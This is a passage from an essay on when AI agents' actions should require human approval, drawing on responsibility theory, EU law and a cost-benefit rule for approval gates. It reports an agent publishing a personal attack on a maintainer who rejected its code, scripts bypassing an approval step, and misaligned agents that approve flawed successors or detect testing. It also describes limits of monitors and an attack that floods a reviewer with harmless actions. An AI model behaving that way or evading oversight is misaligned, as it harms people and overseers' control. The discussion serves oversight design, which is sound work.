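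They concede that this restricts the account to cases with a principal who has such a role. It fits the clinic's manager well, but it fits someone whose agent buys her concert tickets less well. Roles also overlap. The manager, the doctor who wrote the notes and the company that stores them may all owe the same patient confidentiality, and the patient cannot tell from the agent's conduct which of them should answer to her. The appeal to roles shows how a reason can belong to someone in particular, but finding who must answer will often still take tracing. To decide about sign-off, a principal can ask whether the system would respond to a sufficient reason against an action, and does not first have to settle whose reason it is.

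### When reasons favour no single option

Sometimes the reasons permit several options but make none of them best, which Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, but they are hardly equal. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, but for many people it would not.

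The clinic's reply to the complaint about its receptionist may be a case of this kind. One possible letter apologises without reservation, and another explains that she was dealing with an emergency and stands by her. Suppose both are honest and considerate. Tracking then doesn't settle which to send, because the agent could send either without ignoring a reason that should have stopped it. Restricting the agent to normative reasons doesn't help, since they are what leave the choice open. Giving each reason a number would produce an answer, but Kozlovski objects that this might mean inventing a unit of measurement. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over grievances such as unpaid wages, and finds it absurd to think of calculating the ideal response.

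This objection is weaker against a rule about sign-off than against a complete theory of control. The reasons may allow either of two letters but still rule out a third that names another patient, and the manager can test whether the agent would avoid sending the third.

Perhaps a person should choose between the two remaining options. Kozlovski cites Goodman for the view that AI systems should not make recommendations in such cases. Ruth Chang's work suggests why it might matter who chooses. She holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that a person facing such options can create a reason for one by committing herself to it. A clinic that stands by its receptionist is deciding, in a small way, what kind of employer to be, and nobody at the clinic has made that decision if the agent picks the letter.

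On the other hand, Raz thinks that most of the time people's reasons don't settle which option to choose. An agent that stopped in every such case would have to ask whether to order blue folders or green ones. Kozlovski warns that if these cases are common, refusing to make recommendations could severely limit a system's usefulness.

So the lack of a best option is not enough to require human sign-off. It seems to matter more whether the choice commits someone to something important or decides between people with competing claims. Kozlovski describes a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons would equally have allowed giving it to patient B. If B's family asks why, the doctor cannot just cite A's age, because other facts favoured B. She could explain the hospital's priorities only if someone there had chosen them.

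Ordinary sign-off is a poor way to make these choices. The manager sees only one finished letter, and because nothing is wrong with it, she has no grounds to refuse it. Kozlovski worries that people in this position will stop contesting a system's recommendations and feel less ownership of their decisions. Showing the manager both letters would give her a real choice. She could also set a rule for the agent to follow, such as that the clinic always apologises to anyone who has waited more than an hour.

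### Approval as one way of tracking reasons

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Asaro and O'Connell, have argued that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda replied that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure beforehand, such as NATO's, can keep enough control without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be close to the act in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to apply those procedures. Wood (2025) also defends weapons that select and attack targets without human input at the time, arguing that limits set in advance can keep control and responsibility clear. If control over weapons does not require approval of every act, it is hard to see why control over a glove order would.

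Designers can also remove the opportunity for a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep them apart from it. Similarly, the clinic could give its agent an export function that releases only the records of visits an insurer has asked about.

Approval is therefore one of several ways to make a system track reasons. Leaving aside whether someone must answer for the action, the clinic needs the manager's sign-off only where the system would otherwise fail to respond to a sufficient reason against the action. The clinic could check this by comparing what would happen with and without the sign-off.

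| Reason against the action | Without sign-off | With sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse has emailed to say she is allergic to latex | The agent reads the email and drops the glove order | The same |
| The insurer asked about one visit | The export function releases only that visit | The same |
| A former patient's lawyer has written by post about his records | The agent never sees the letter and deletes the records | The manager has read the letter and refuses |
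| A relative's test results are misfiled under the visit | The agent sends them | The manager has nine seconds to look, and approves them |

Only the deletion is a good case for sign-off. The misfiled results need a different remedy, such as a check that every page carries the right patient's name, or more time for the manager. These answers depend on how the clinic has set up the agent's work as well as on the type of action. If the clinic removed the agent's access to the mailbox, the glove order would need approval from someone who had read the nurse's email.

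## When must a person be able to answer for an action, and does signing achieve that?

Even if the manager's approval never changes what an insurer receives, a patient may want someone at the clinic who can tell her why the insurer has her records. Whether the clinic owes her such a person, and whether the manager's signature would provide one, depends on what it means to be answerable for an action.

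### Being answerable and being to blame

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) connects moral responsibility with attitudes that depend on a person's judgement of reasons. If the manager believes a file is safe to send and then finds that her grounds were bad, she should stop believing it. It makes sense to ask her to defend that belief, but not a headache, because a headache doesn't depend on her judgement of reasons.

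Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) builds on this idea. Smith argues that a person is morally responsible for whatever reflects her own judgement about reasons, which means that it makes sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it. Nobody can justify her height, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a causal explanation. But Smith holds people responsible for many things they never decide to do, such as failing to notice something, because what a person notices often reflects what she thinks is important. A manager who approves a file without opening it would usually be answerable for that, even if opening it never crossed her mind.

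Someone who must answer for an action has not necessarily done anything wrong. Smith holds that blame always includes an implicit demand for justification, so it makes sense only towards someone answerable. In Smith's view, whether that person deserves blame depends on whether she broke a moral norm. Baum and colleagues describe two kinds of answer that rule blame out. The manager could justify sending fifteen years of records by showing that the insurer asked about a condition that began fifteen years ago, so sending them was not wrong. Or she could offer an excuse, such as that the approval screen listed only one visit. She would then be admitting that the file should have stayed at the clinic but denying that it is fair to blame her.

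According to Smith, Scanlon had moved away from part of this view by 2008. He put more weight on what a person's attitudes mean for her relationships with others. He also no longer thought that moral criticism contained a demand for justification, although Smith still did.

### One kind of responsibility or three

Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, who argued in a 2011 paper with the same main title that there are three distinct kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgement, and accountability concerns her regard for others. Someone could be responsible in one of these ways and not in the others.

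Shoemaker's example of attributability without answerability is a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her love reveals something about her, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith suspects that the love rests on reasons, because a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. Smith admits that such examples cannot settle the matter. Her better argument is that Shoemaker's standard would make people responsible for too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder also explains much of what a person does, and hardly anyone thinks that people are responsible for having it.

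Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability using two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, Martha hints every year at the anniversary present she would like, but George brings her carnations, her least favourite flower, and she is privately disappointed. In the second, she discovers that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that George is answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that he is answerable for both and that the affairs are simply worse. If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, her anger could not give George a new kind of responsibility, because what he did would be the same.

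Smith's reply succeeds if accountability depends on how other people react, but it is weaker if accountability depends on which demands a person has violated. Smith observes that Shoemaker defines accountability in both ways. Both philosophers would agree, though, that a well-informed spokesman is not answerable for a decision that reflects only somebody else's judgement. A manager who approves files without looking at them is in a similar position. She can report what the agent did, and she is answerable for approving it blind, but she has no reasons of her own for sending those particular pages.

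### What "why did you do it?" asks for

Smith and Shoemaker assume that people answer for what they do by giving reasons, but O'Brien (2021) argues in *Answerability Without Reasons* that the most basic kind of answerability is not about giving reasons. Suppose a woman has decided to take the number 78 bus into town at noon, but when the 78 and the 550 arrive together, she starts to board the 550. A bystander who asks why she isn't getting on the 78 is pointing out that she isn't doing what she set out to do. He isn't asking for her reasons for going to town.

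O'Brien calls the things a person must do to carry out an intention "practical standards". People weigh reasons against each other before they decide, but they don't weigh practical standards this way, since someone making tea must both boil the water and fetch the pot. A person can decide well and then perform badly, and O'Brien thinks "why?" is fundamentally a question about the performance.

She is not writing about moral responsibility, and a patient who asks why an insurer has her psychiatrist's letters probably does want reasons. But the patient may also want to know how the letters got into the file when the insurer had asked only about a visit in March. If the agent put the file together, the manager could have excellent reasons for replying to the insurer and still not know how the letters got there. The manager would not learn this by signing the release, but could find out from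 the agent's log, or might already know how the export function selects pages. Someone who is going to answer for an agent's work therefore needs to understand how the agent does it, which is also part of what tracing requires.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose nobody at the clinic did anything wrong. The manager chose a reputable product, tested it and checked its work every week, but a fault that nobody could have foreseen sent a patient's file to a stranger. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people in her position must still answer for the harm. Under his principle of strict moral answerability, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

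Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand that the driver acknowledge his part in the death and explain what care he took. The answer can be short, for instance that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. He owes it to them even if they already know all the facts.

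Kiener draws on John Gardner's claim that a reason to do something does not disappear when someone fails to do it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver likewise had reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can no longer do that, so he should do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and so harm them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Kiener (2025) has since written a book centred on the idea.

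Strict answerability is milder than strict liability in law, under which a court can punish someone or make him pay compensation no matter how careful he was. Under strict answerability, the driver's care is a large part of what he has to tell the parents, and it can spare him their blame.

Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable. As Baum and colleagues report his objection, people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did, which requires both the ability and the opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation. The driver had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The driver could do nothing at the moment of the accident, but he had many chances before it to take precautions, such as checking his brakes. The point of checking brakes is to avoid running people over, so when he checked them he was already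 responding to the reason against running someone over.

Shoemaker could accept this and say that the driver is answerable for his precautions rather than for the death. If the brakes were in perfect order, the driver has no judgement about them to reconsider. Kiener's better argument is that the driver would behave badly if he walked away. That shows he owes the parents something, although a critic could call it decency instead of responsibility. The clinic doesn't have to settle which it is, because either way the patient whose file went to a stranger has a claim to hear from someone who had a duty to protect it.

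Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's reply to people who use AI agents. Setting an agent's limits, reading its logs and revising the limits are all precautions, so a principal who does these things has had her opportunity even if she never saw the action that caused the harm. They also say that the people who may demand an answer are those whose interests the principal had to protect. At the clinic, that would include the patient and the relative whose test results were in the file. They keep their right to an answer even though the manager cannot reconstruct why the agent chose those pages.

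### What a signature could add

If Kiener is right, the manager took on the duty to answer when she put the agent to work on patients' files, so her signature on a particular file cannot create that duty. The signature could still be useful if it left a record of the decision, gave the patient the name of someone to ask, or showed that a person had considered the reasons.

A signature is weak evidence that the signer considered the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024) for a person approving an action to have real control over it. She must be able to stop or change the action, to see the relevant evidence beforehand, and to exercise her own judgement instead of following a forced default, and she must intend to do the job. A manager with nine seconds for each file does not have time to see the evidence.

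If the manager had time to review the file, she could tell the patient, "I saw that the insurer had asked about March, and I checked that we sent only March." Without sign-off, she could say that she had restricted the agent to the visits insurers ask about and had checked fifty of its files last month. That is also a real answer, and a better one than "I approved it" from someone who hadn't looked, but it explains only how the clinic treats files in general. If a patient has a good claim to have somebody think about her own case, the manager can meet that claim only by looking at the case.

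Signing adds little to the record, because software can log what the agent sent, when, and under which instructions without anyone's approval, and an approval entry shows only that somebody clicked. It may not even show that the click controlled anything. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak reports that when components were missing from her own approval queue, scripts bypassed the step that should have waited for a person. A record is more useful to the patient if the approver has to write down her reason, because the patient can then dispute it.

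A name is valuable because of a difficulty that Kiener raises. When an AI system causes harm, many people may satisfy his principle at once. The manager, the programmer who wrote the export function, the tester who passed it and the executive who rushed its release could all have contributed to sending one file to the wrong place. Each is answerable for the whole harm, since the tester's involvement does not reduce the programmer's duty to explain himself. Questioning everybody is impractical, but picking one person seems arbitrary and unfair. Kiener's solution is for someone to take responsibility. By declaring that she will answer, she gives others permission to question her, and they do her no injustice by doing so.

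A person can declare once that she will answer for everything an agent does. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an opinion piece by the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, proposes that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises the range of things the agent may do and answers for its actions, even those outside that range. Schiavi gives the example of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Matplotlib code library. After Shambaugh rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him, but anonymously. A public name would have given Shambaugh someone to hold answerable, even if nobody had to approve the agent's posts. But preventing the attack from appearing would have required approval or some other check.

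Organisations can also be answerable in law without anybody's signature. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, even though no employee had approved the message.

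### The moral crumple zone

A signature can also do harm, because it attracts blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure she could hardly control. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

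One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, made the accident worse by acting on that belief, and received much of the blame.

The clinic's manager could easily be put in the same position if she sees a one-line summary, the relative's test results are on page 40, and her name is on the release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that if a reviewer cannot see the relevant evidence or cannot stop the action, attaching her name to it moves accountability towards the person with the least practical control. The book also cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions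 the policies gave them.

In principle, strict answerability should help with this, even though it requires people to answer for harm they could not have prevented, because the manager's answer can be an excuse. If she says that she had nine seconds to read forty pages, the patient should next question whoever decided that nine seconds was enough. Baum and colleagues would also hold the software's provider answerable if the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, but the manager would remain answerable too.

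Organisations under pressure don't always separate asking for an explanation from assigning blame. A signature under the words "reviewed and approved" also makes the manager's excuse sound like an admission that she lied. The clinic could partly avoid these problems by recording what she checked, and by naming the person who designed the procedure as well as the person who carried it out.

### Decisions that institutions reserve for people

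Some institutions require a human to sign, whatever a machine could do. Judges sign their judgments. California has long required that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since 2025, its law has expressly barred AI tools from making that decision. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" with legally prescribed training has certified it.

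The qualified person relies on laboratory staff and the company's quality system rather than testing each batch herself, and she certifies that the company has made and checked the batch as the law requires. Even this demanding form of sign-off depends heavily on other people's work. It differs from the manager's nine-second sign-off because the qualified person has the expertise to understand the evidence and the authority to hold the batch back.

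AI companies face the same choice about their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents led 26% of its research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents. It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leave to people. Anthropic, for example, has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

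Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will not delegate, and to test whether the people making those decisions use their own judgement. A company would plant flawed proposals among the agents' real ones and report what share of the flawed ones the human decision-makers overrode. The clinic's manager could test her clerk the same way.

### What European law requires

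EU law does not generally require a person to approve each thing an AI agent does. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and assisting judges, but probably not an agent that only orders a clinic's supplies.

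The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. A person can have all these abilities without approving anything in advance. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that oversight through limits set beforehand is compatible with Article 14, as long as it is effective.

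One paragraph of the article does require something like sign-off. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's preamble says final decision-making by courts "must remain a human-driven activity".

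Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The date for a particular system therefore depends on its category and on the final terms of that amendment.

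Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In those cases a machine may decide first, and a human becomes involved if the person asks.

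Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee give token approval to every decision. The oversight has to be meaningful, and the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company,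 since SCHUFA would say it had made no decision and the lender would usually not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling concerned a company that passes scores to other companies, but its reasoning should worry anyone who relies on routine approval. If the clinic's agent ranked patients for scarce appointments and the receptionist always accepted the ranking, her approval would be poor evidence that a person had decided who had to wait.

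### Should any decision need a person, however good the agent is?

One can argue for reserving a decision for people without assuming that they would make it better. A defendant can reasonably want a judge who has heard her case and could have decided otherwise. The state is about to do something to her, and a judge must give reasons for it in public and can be overruled by a higher court. Schiavi adds that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness.

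Li and colleagues claim more generally that every AI system serving human purposes needs human judgement. As part of their argument, they prove that a monitor that reads only a system's own record cannot always tell whether the system has drifted from its goal. Two runs can leave identical records even though only one has drifted, so the monitor must give both the same verdict and get one wrong.

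However, the proof shows only that the monitor needs information from outside the record. A database is as good as a person for checking whether a paper in a bibliography exists. Li and colleagues accept that organisations can automate routine checks after validating them, but argue that people must authorise the goal and any changes to it, because the system's authority has to come from someone. That is a reason for people to approve the clinic's policy on releasing files, but not each release under it.

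Inside AI companies, a person should stay in charge because nobody can yet reliably establish whether an agent is trustworthy. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent could approve the deployment of a successor with the same fault, and this would be harder to notice if the agent were more competent. Evidence that an agent makes good decisions is also less reassuring if the agent can recognise when it is being tested. The company needs a decision-maker whose judgement does not depend on the agent being judged.

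The main argument against reserving decisions for people is that requiring a signature can make the decisions worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions about whether to release a product and gets 10 wrong. A human signatory catches 3 of the 10 mistakes but also wrongly reverses 1% of the 990 good decisions, which is about 10. That leaves about 17 wrong decisions instead of 10. The signature may still be worth having if a wrong reversal only delays a delivery and a wrong release could kill someone, but it may not be worth having in a hospital, where delay can also kill.

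The signatory's judgement may also decline as the agent improves. Li and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation gives operators less practice while leaving them the hardest cases. A doctor who has approved a thousand correct prescriptions in a row has had little recent practice in writing one. Some philosophers also doubt that human responsibility is always worth preserving. John Danaher has argued that handing certain tragic choices to machines could be good because it would relieve people of the burden of making them.

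These objections are much stronger for medicine and product safety than for courts. If a signature is meant to prevent harm, an institution should be willing to drop it once evidence shows that it causes more harm than it prevents. The qualified person could then answer for the process that releases the medicine without certifying each batch. But a defendant would still have reason to want a judge even if a sentencing system were more accurate, because she wants more than accuracy. Companies should also have people decide how far to trust the agents themselves, at least until someone independent can verify that an agent is trustworthy. These decisions are few enough for a person to consider each one properly.

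## How can responsiveness to reasons decide which actions need approval?

For most of what an AI agent does, nobody is entitled to have a human decide. The principal can then treat sign-off purely as a safeguard and ask whether requesting approval would prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. That depends on how often there is a sufficient reason against the action, and on how the agent and the approver respond when there is one. The rule below combines these quantities. It is reconstructed from the philosophical accounts, but none of the philosophers proposed it, and it is not a standard in use.

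### The rule

Suppose the clinic's agent is about to send a patient's file to an insurer, and the manager has to decide whether such releases should wait for her approval. The rule uses seven quantities:

- q is the chance that there is a sufficient reason against the release.
- a is the chance that the agent, if there is such a reason, holds back or asks of its own accord.
- h is the chance that the approver refuses, if there is such a reason and the agent has not held back.
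- L is the loss the clinic avoids when she refuses a bad release.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly her time.
- w is the chance that she refuses a release with nothing wrong with it.
- V is the value the clinic loses when she does that.

An approval gate prevents harm only when there is a sufficient reason against the action (probability q), the agent fails to respond to it (1 − a), and the approver does respond (h). If the harm would cause a loss L, the expected benefit of asking is q(1 − a)hL. The gate adds nothing when the agent asks of its own accord, because the approver would see the request anyway.

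Each request costs c. A fraction 1 − q of releases are sound, and the manager wrongly refuses a share w of them, at a cost of V each time. The clinic should therefore require approval when

q(1 − a)hL > c + (1 − q)wV

Strictly, the clinic doesn't pay c when the agent has already held back, but this makes almost no difference if q is small.

Both a and h combine receptivity with reactivity, as the clerk's rate of stopping bad files did.

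In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) trace this weighing of expected losses to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose between acting and consulting its user. The separate terms for how the agent and the approver respond to reasons come from the philosophical accounts.

### A worked example

Suppose that only one release in 1,000 still has a sufficient reason against it, because the clinic's export function already limits each release to the visit the insurer asked about. The agent holds back in 90% of those cases, so one release in 10,000 is a bad one that gets past it. A bad release costs the clinic $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per release. Asking the manager for approval costs $0.50, and the manager never refuses a sound release.

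The agent should ask if the manager would refuse more than 10% of the bad releases that reach her, because a request is then worth more than it costs. A request is worth $0.85 if she would refuse 17% of them, but only $0.25 if she would refuse 5%. These rates are low, but in an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers reviewing commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, a request would be worth $0.68.

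The answer also changes quickly with the other quantities. If the agent held back in 99% of bad cases instead of 90%, a request would be worth less than nine cents even with h at 17%. Wrong refusals matter because there are 999 sound releases for each bad one. If a sound release is worth $40 and the manager wrongly refuses 1% of them, the cost of each request rises by $0.40 to $0.90, so the request worth $0.85 now costs more than it is worth.

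The rule compares asking with allowing, but the clinic could also forbid the agent from sending files. Here, allowing is better than forbidding only if a sound release is worth more than the expected loss of about $5. With h at 17% and no wrong refusals, asking is better than forbidding if a sound release is worth more than about $4.65.

### What the rule adds to judging actions by risk

Suppose the agent never responds to a reason against its action (a = 0), while the approver always does (h = 1) and never refuses a sound action. The rule then becomes qL > c, a plain risk rule under which the agent asks whenever the expected loss from the action exceeds the cost of asking. In the example, this rule values a request at $50 and requires approval for any release that could cost more than $500.

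A risk rule can work well even though those assumptions are false, because the principal can raise the threshold. If a were 0.9 and h were 0.17 for every action, requiring approval when qL exceeded $29.41 would give the same decisions as the full rule. So the new criterion is worth adding only if responsiveness differs between kinds of action or ways of asking.

There is some evidence that h varies with the type of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants approved or denied each of a simulated agent's actions. They approved 88% of its unrequested phone calls to an airport but only 21% of its unrequested public posts about the user's travels. If overreach always counts as a sufficient reason against an action, h was about 12% for the calls and 79% for the posts.

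But the other five kinds of overreach, which included buying $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting a file and reading private messages, all had approval rates between 32% and 35%. A single value of h would fit all five. Some participants may also have approved the phone call because they thought it was harmless, which would not show that they ignored a sufficient reason against it.

Research on reviewing AI-written answers suggests that what an approver is likely to contribute can matter even when two cases carry the same risk. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by multiplying the chance of an error by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of review. They note that this gives the same ranking as risk alone when the other factors are constant.

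The researchers tested both rankings on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Both rankings selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the risk ranking selected about 43 that could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the other ranking. No people reviewed the answers, and the researchers assigned the fixability scores themselves. Fixability also corresponds only roughly to h, because a manager can stop a bad letter without knowing how to rewrite it.

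*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) comes closer to measuring the approver, with a method that predicts how a particular human reader would respond to a case and how much that response would improve the final decision. Across 25 pairings of readers and tasks, the method produced better decisions on average than two existing ways of choosing which cases people review, whether the readers could review 5% of cases or 50%. A reader's expertise is useful only where it would change a decision that matters, so knowing where the reader has expertise was not enough to choose the cases.

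### Requests compete for the same attention

The rule evaluates each request separately and treats h as fixed, but a person who receives more requests may review each one less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people reviewing code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve. Growing trust in the agents could explain some of this, but the reviewers' comments fit habituation better.

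Each request can therefore meet the rule for requiring approval, even though reviewing all of them makes the clinic worse off. Suppose the agent makes 10 file releases a day, with an expected loss of $5 each, and 90 supply orders, with an expected loss of $1.50 each. The manager catches 60% of problems when she reviews 10 requests a day but only 20% when she reviews 100. At the 60% rate, reviewing an order prevents $0.90 of expected loss and costs $0.50, so orders seem to need approval too.

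| Requests sent to the manager | h | Daily loss avoided | Daily cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 releases | 60% | $30 | $5 | $25 |
| 10 releases and 90 orders | 20% | $37 | $50 | −$13 |

Adding the orders costs the clinic $38 a day, partly because the manager now misses file problems she used to catch. The clinic therefore has to set its approval requirements together, counting how each new request affects all the others.

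Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer treats attention as a limited budget. Doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 reviews to 50 raised the share of actions that was safest to send for review only from 64% to 72%.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, no attack succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. These figures, too, depend on the fatigue that Turan assumed.

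A system can also learn to account for human fatigue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to either decide a case itself or send it to a person, based on the case and how much work the person had already done. It outperformed methods that assume people's accuracy never changes, and worked with experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training.

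An approver's time is limited even if they never tire. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts while other work waits. Each extra minute of checking delays all the work still waiting, so c is higher when the queue is long. In this model, the reviewer should check fewer drafts when attention is scarce, and more when errors are more harmful or review is more effective.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for several agents that need information from the same person. No rule that evaluates each agent's task separately is optimal, because the question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so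 the result gives a reason to coordinate requests even if h does not fall.

### How often to check a long task

A long task also raises the question of how many steps an agent should take between checks. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Checking once at the end can mean redoing most of the work, while checking every step can take as long as doing the task by hand.

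For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents. When an agent made an error, the people usually looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Their model adds up the expected time for each of these stages and works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule of checks.

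In one example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and inspecting or redoing a step always takes the same time. Once the user has verified the first step, the quickest schedule is to check after the second, third and fifth. In a later experiment with 48 participants, scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

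Like many models of confirmation, this one assumes that users will recognise a mistake when they look at it, but participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo its work. The clinic's manager could use it to decide when to check a long report the agent is drafting, but redoing earlier steps will not bring back a file that has already reached an insurer.

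### The four clinic actions

The table applies the rule to the clinic's actions, using invented numbers. A glance costs $0.50, a careful three-minute review costs $2.50, and the manager never refuses a sound action.

| Action and type of review | q | a | h | L | Benefit of asking | Cost | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves, glance | 2% | 90% | 50% | $90 | $0.09 | $0.50 | No |
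| Reply to complaint, careful review | 10% | 60% | 70% | $200 | $5.60 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Delete old records, careful review | 5% | 20% | 80% | $20,000 | $640 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Send file to insurer, glance | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | $50,000 | $0.25 | $0.50 | No |
| Send file to insurer, careful review | 0.1% | 90% | 80% | $50,000 | $4.00 | $2.50 | Yes |

The gloves can go ahead, and the deletion should still wait for the manager, who reads the post.

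The complaint and the file show how the rule can give a different result from a risk rule. Multiplying q by L gives an expected loss of $20 for the complaint and $50 for the file, so any risk threshold that requires approval for the complaint also requires it for the file. But a careful look at the complaint is worthwhile, while a glance at the file is not, because the agent already stops most bad releases and the manager would miss nearly all the rest. If she has three minutes for each file, approval is worthwhile there too.

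The combined rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* could not make this distinction because it takes no account of the person the agent asks.

Answerability is a separate ground for sign-off that the formula does not capture. Adding a sum to L would not account for a patient's claim to a human decision, because the expected benefit approaches zero as a approaches 1, and her claim would count for almost nothing if the agent were good enough. The clinic should ask separately whether anyone is owed a decision by a person.

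The patient who complained may well be owed a person's decision, since part of what she wants is for someone at the clinic to consider what happened to her. The patient whose file goes to an insurer usually needs only an explanation, which the manager can give without having approved the release. The agent should ask for approval whenever someone is owed a person's decision, regardless of the formula's result.

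### Measuring failures that rarely happen

The rule needs estimates of a and h for events that a principal may hardly ever see. If the clinic sends 1,000 files a year and one in 10,000 is a bad release that gets past the agent, the manager will see such a case about once a decade, which is too rarely for her to learn her own h.

Like Pistillo and colleagues, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing approvers with planted proposals that are blocked before they take effect. This is probably the best way to measure h, but it takes many planted cases. With 20 of them, an approver who catches 5% of problems in the long run would still catch two or more about a quarter of the time, and so appear to have reached the break-even rate of 10% from the worked example. An approver who catches 17% would catch fewer than two about one time in eight, and the clinic would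 wrongly stop asking her.

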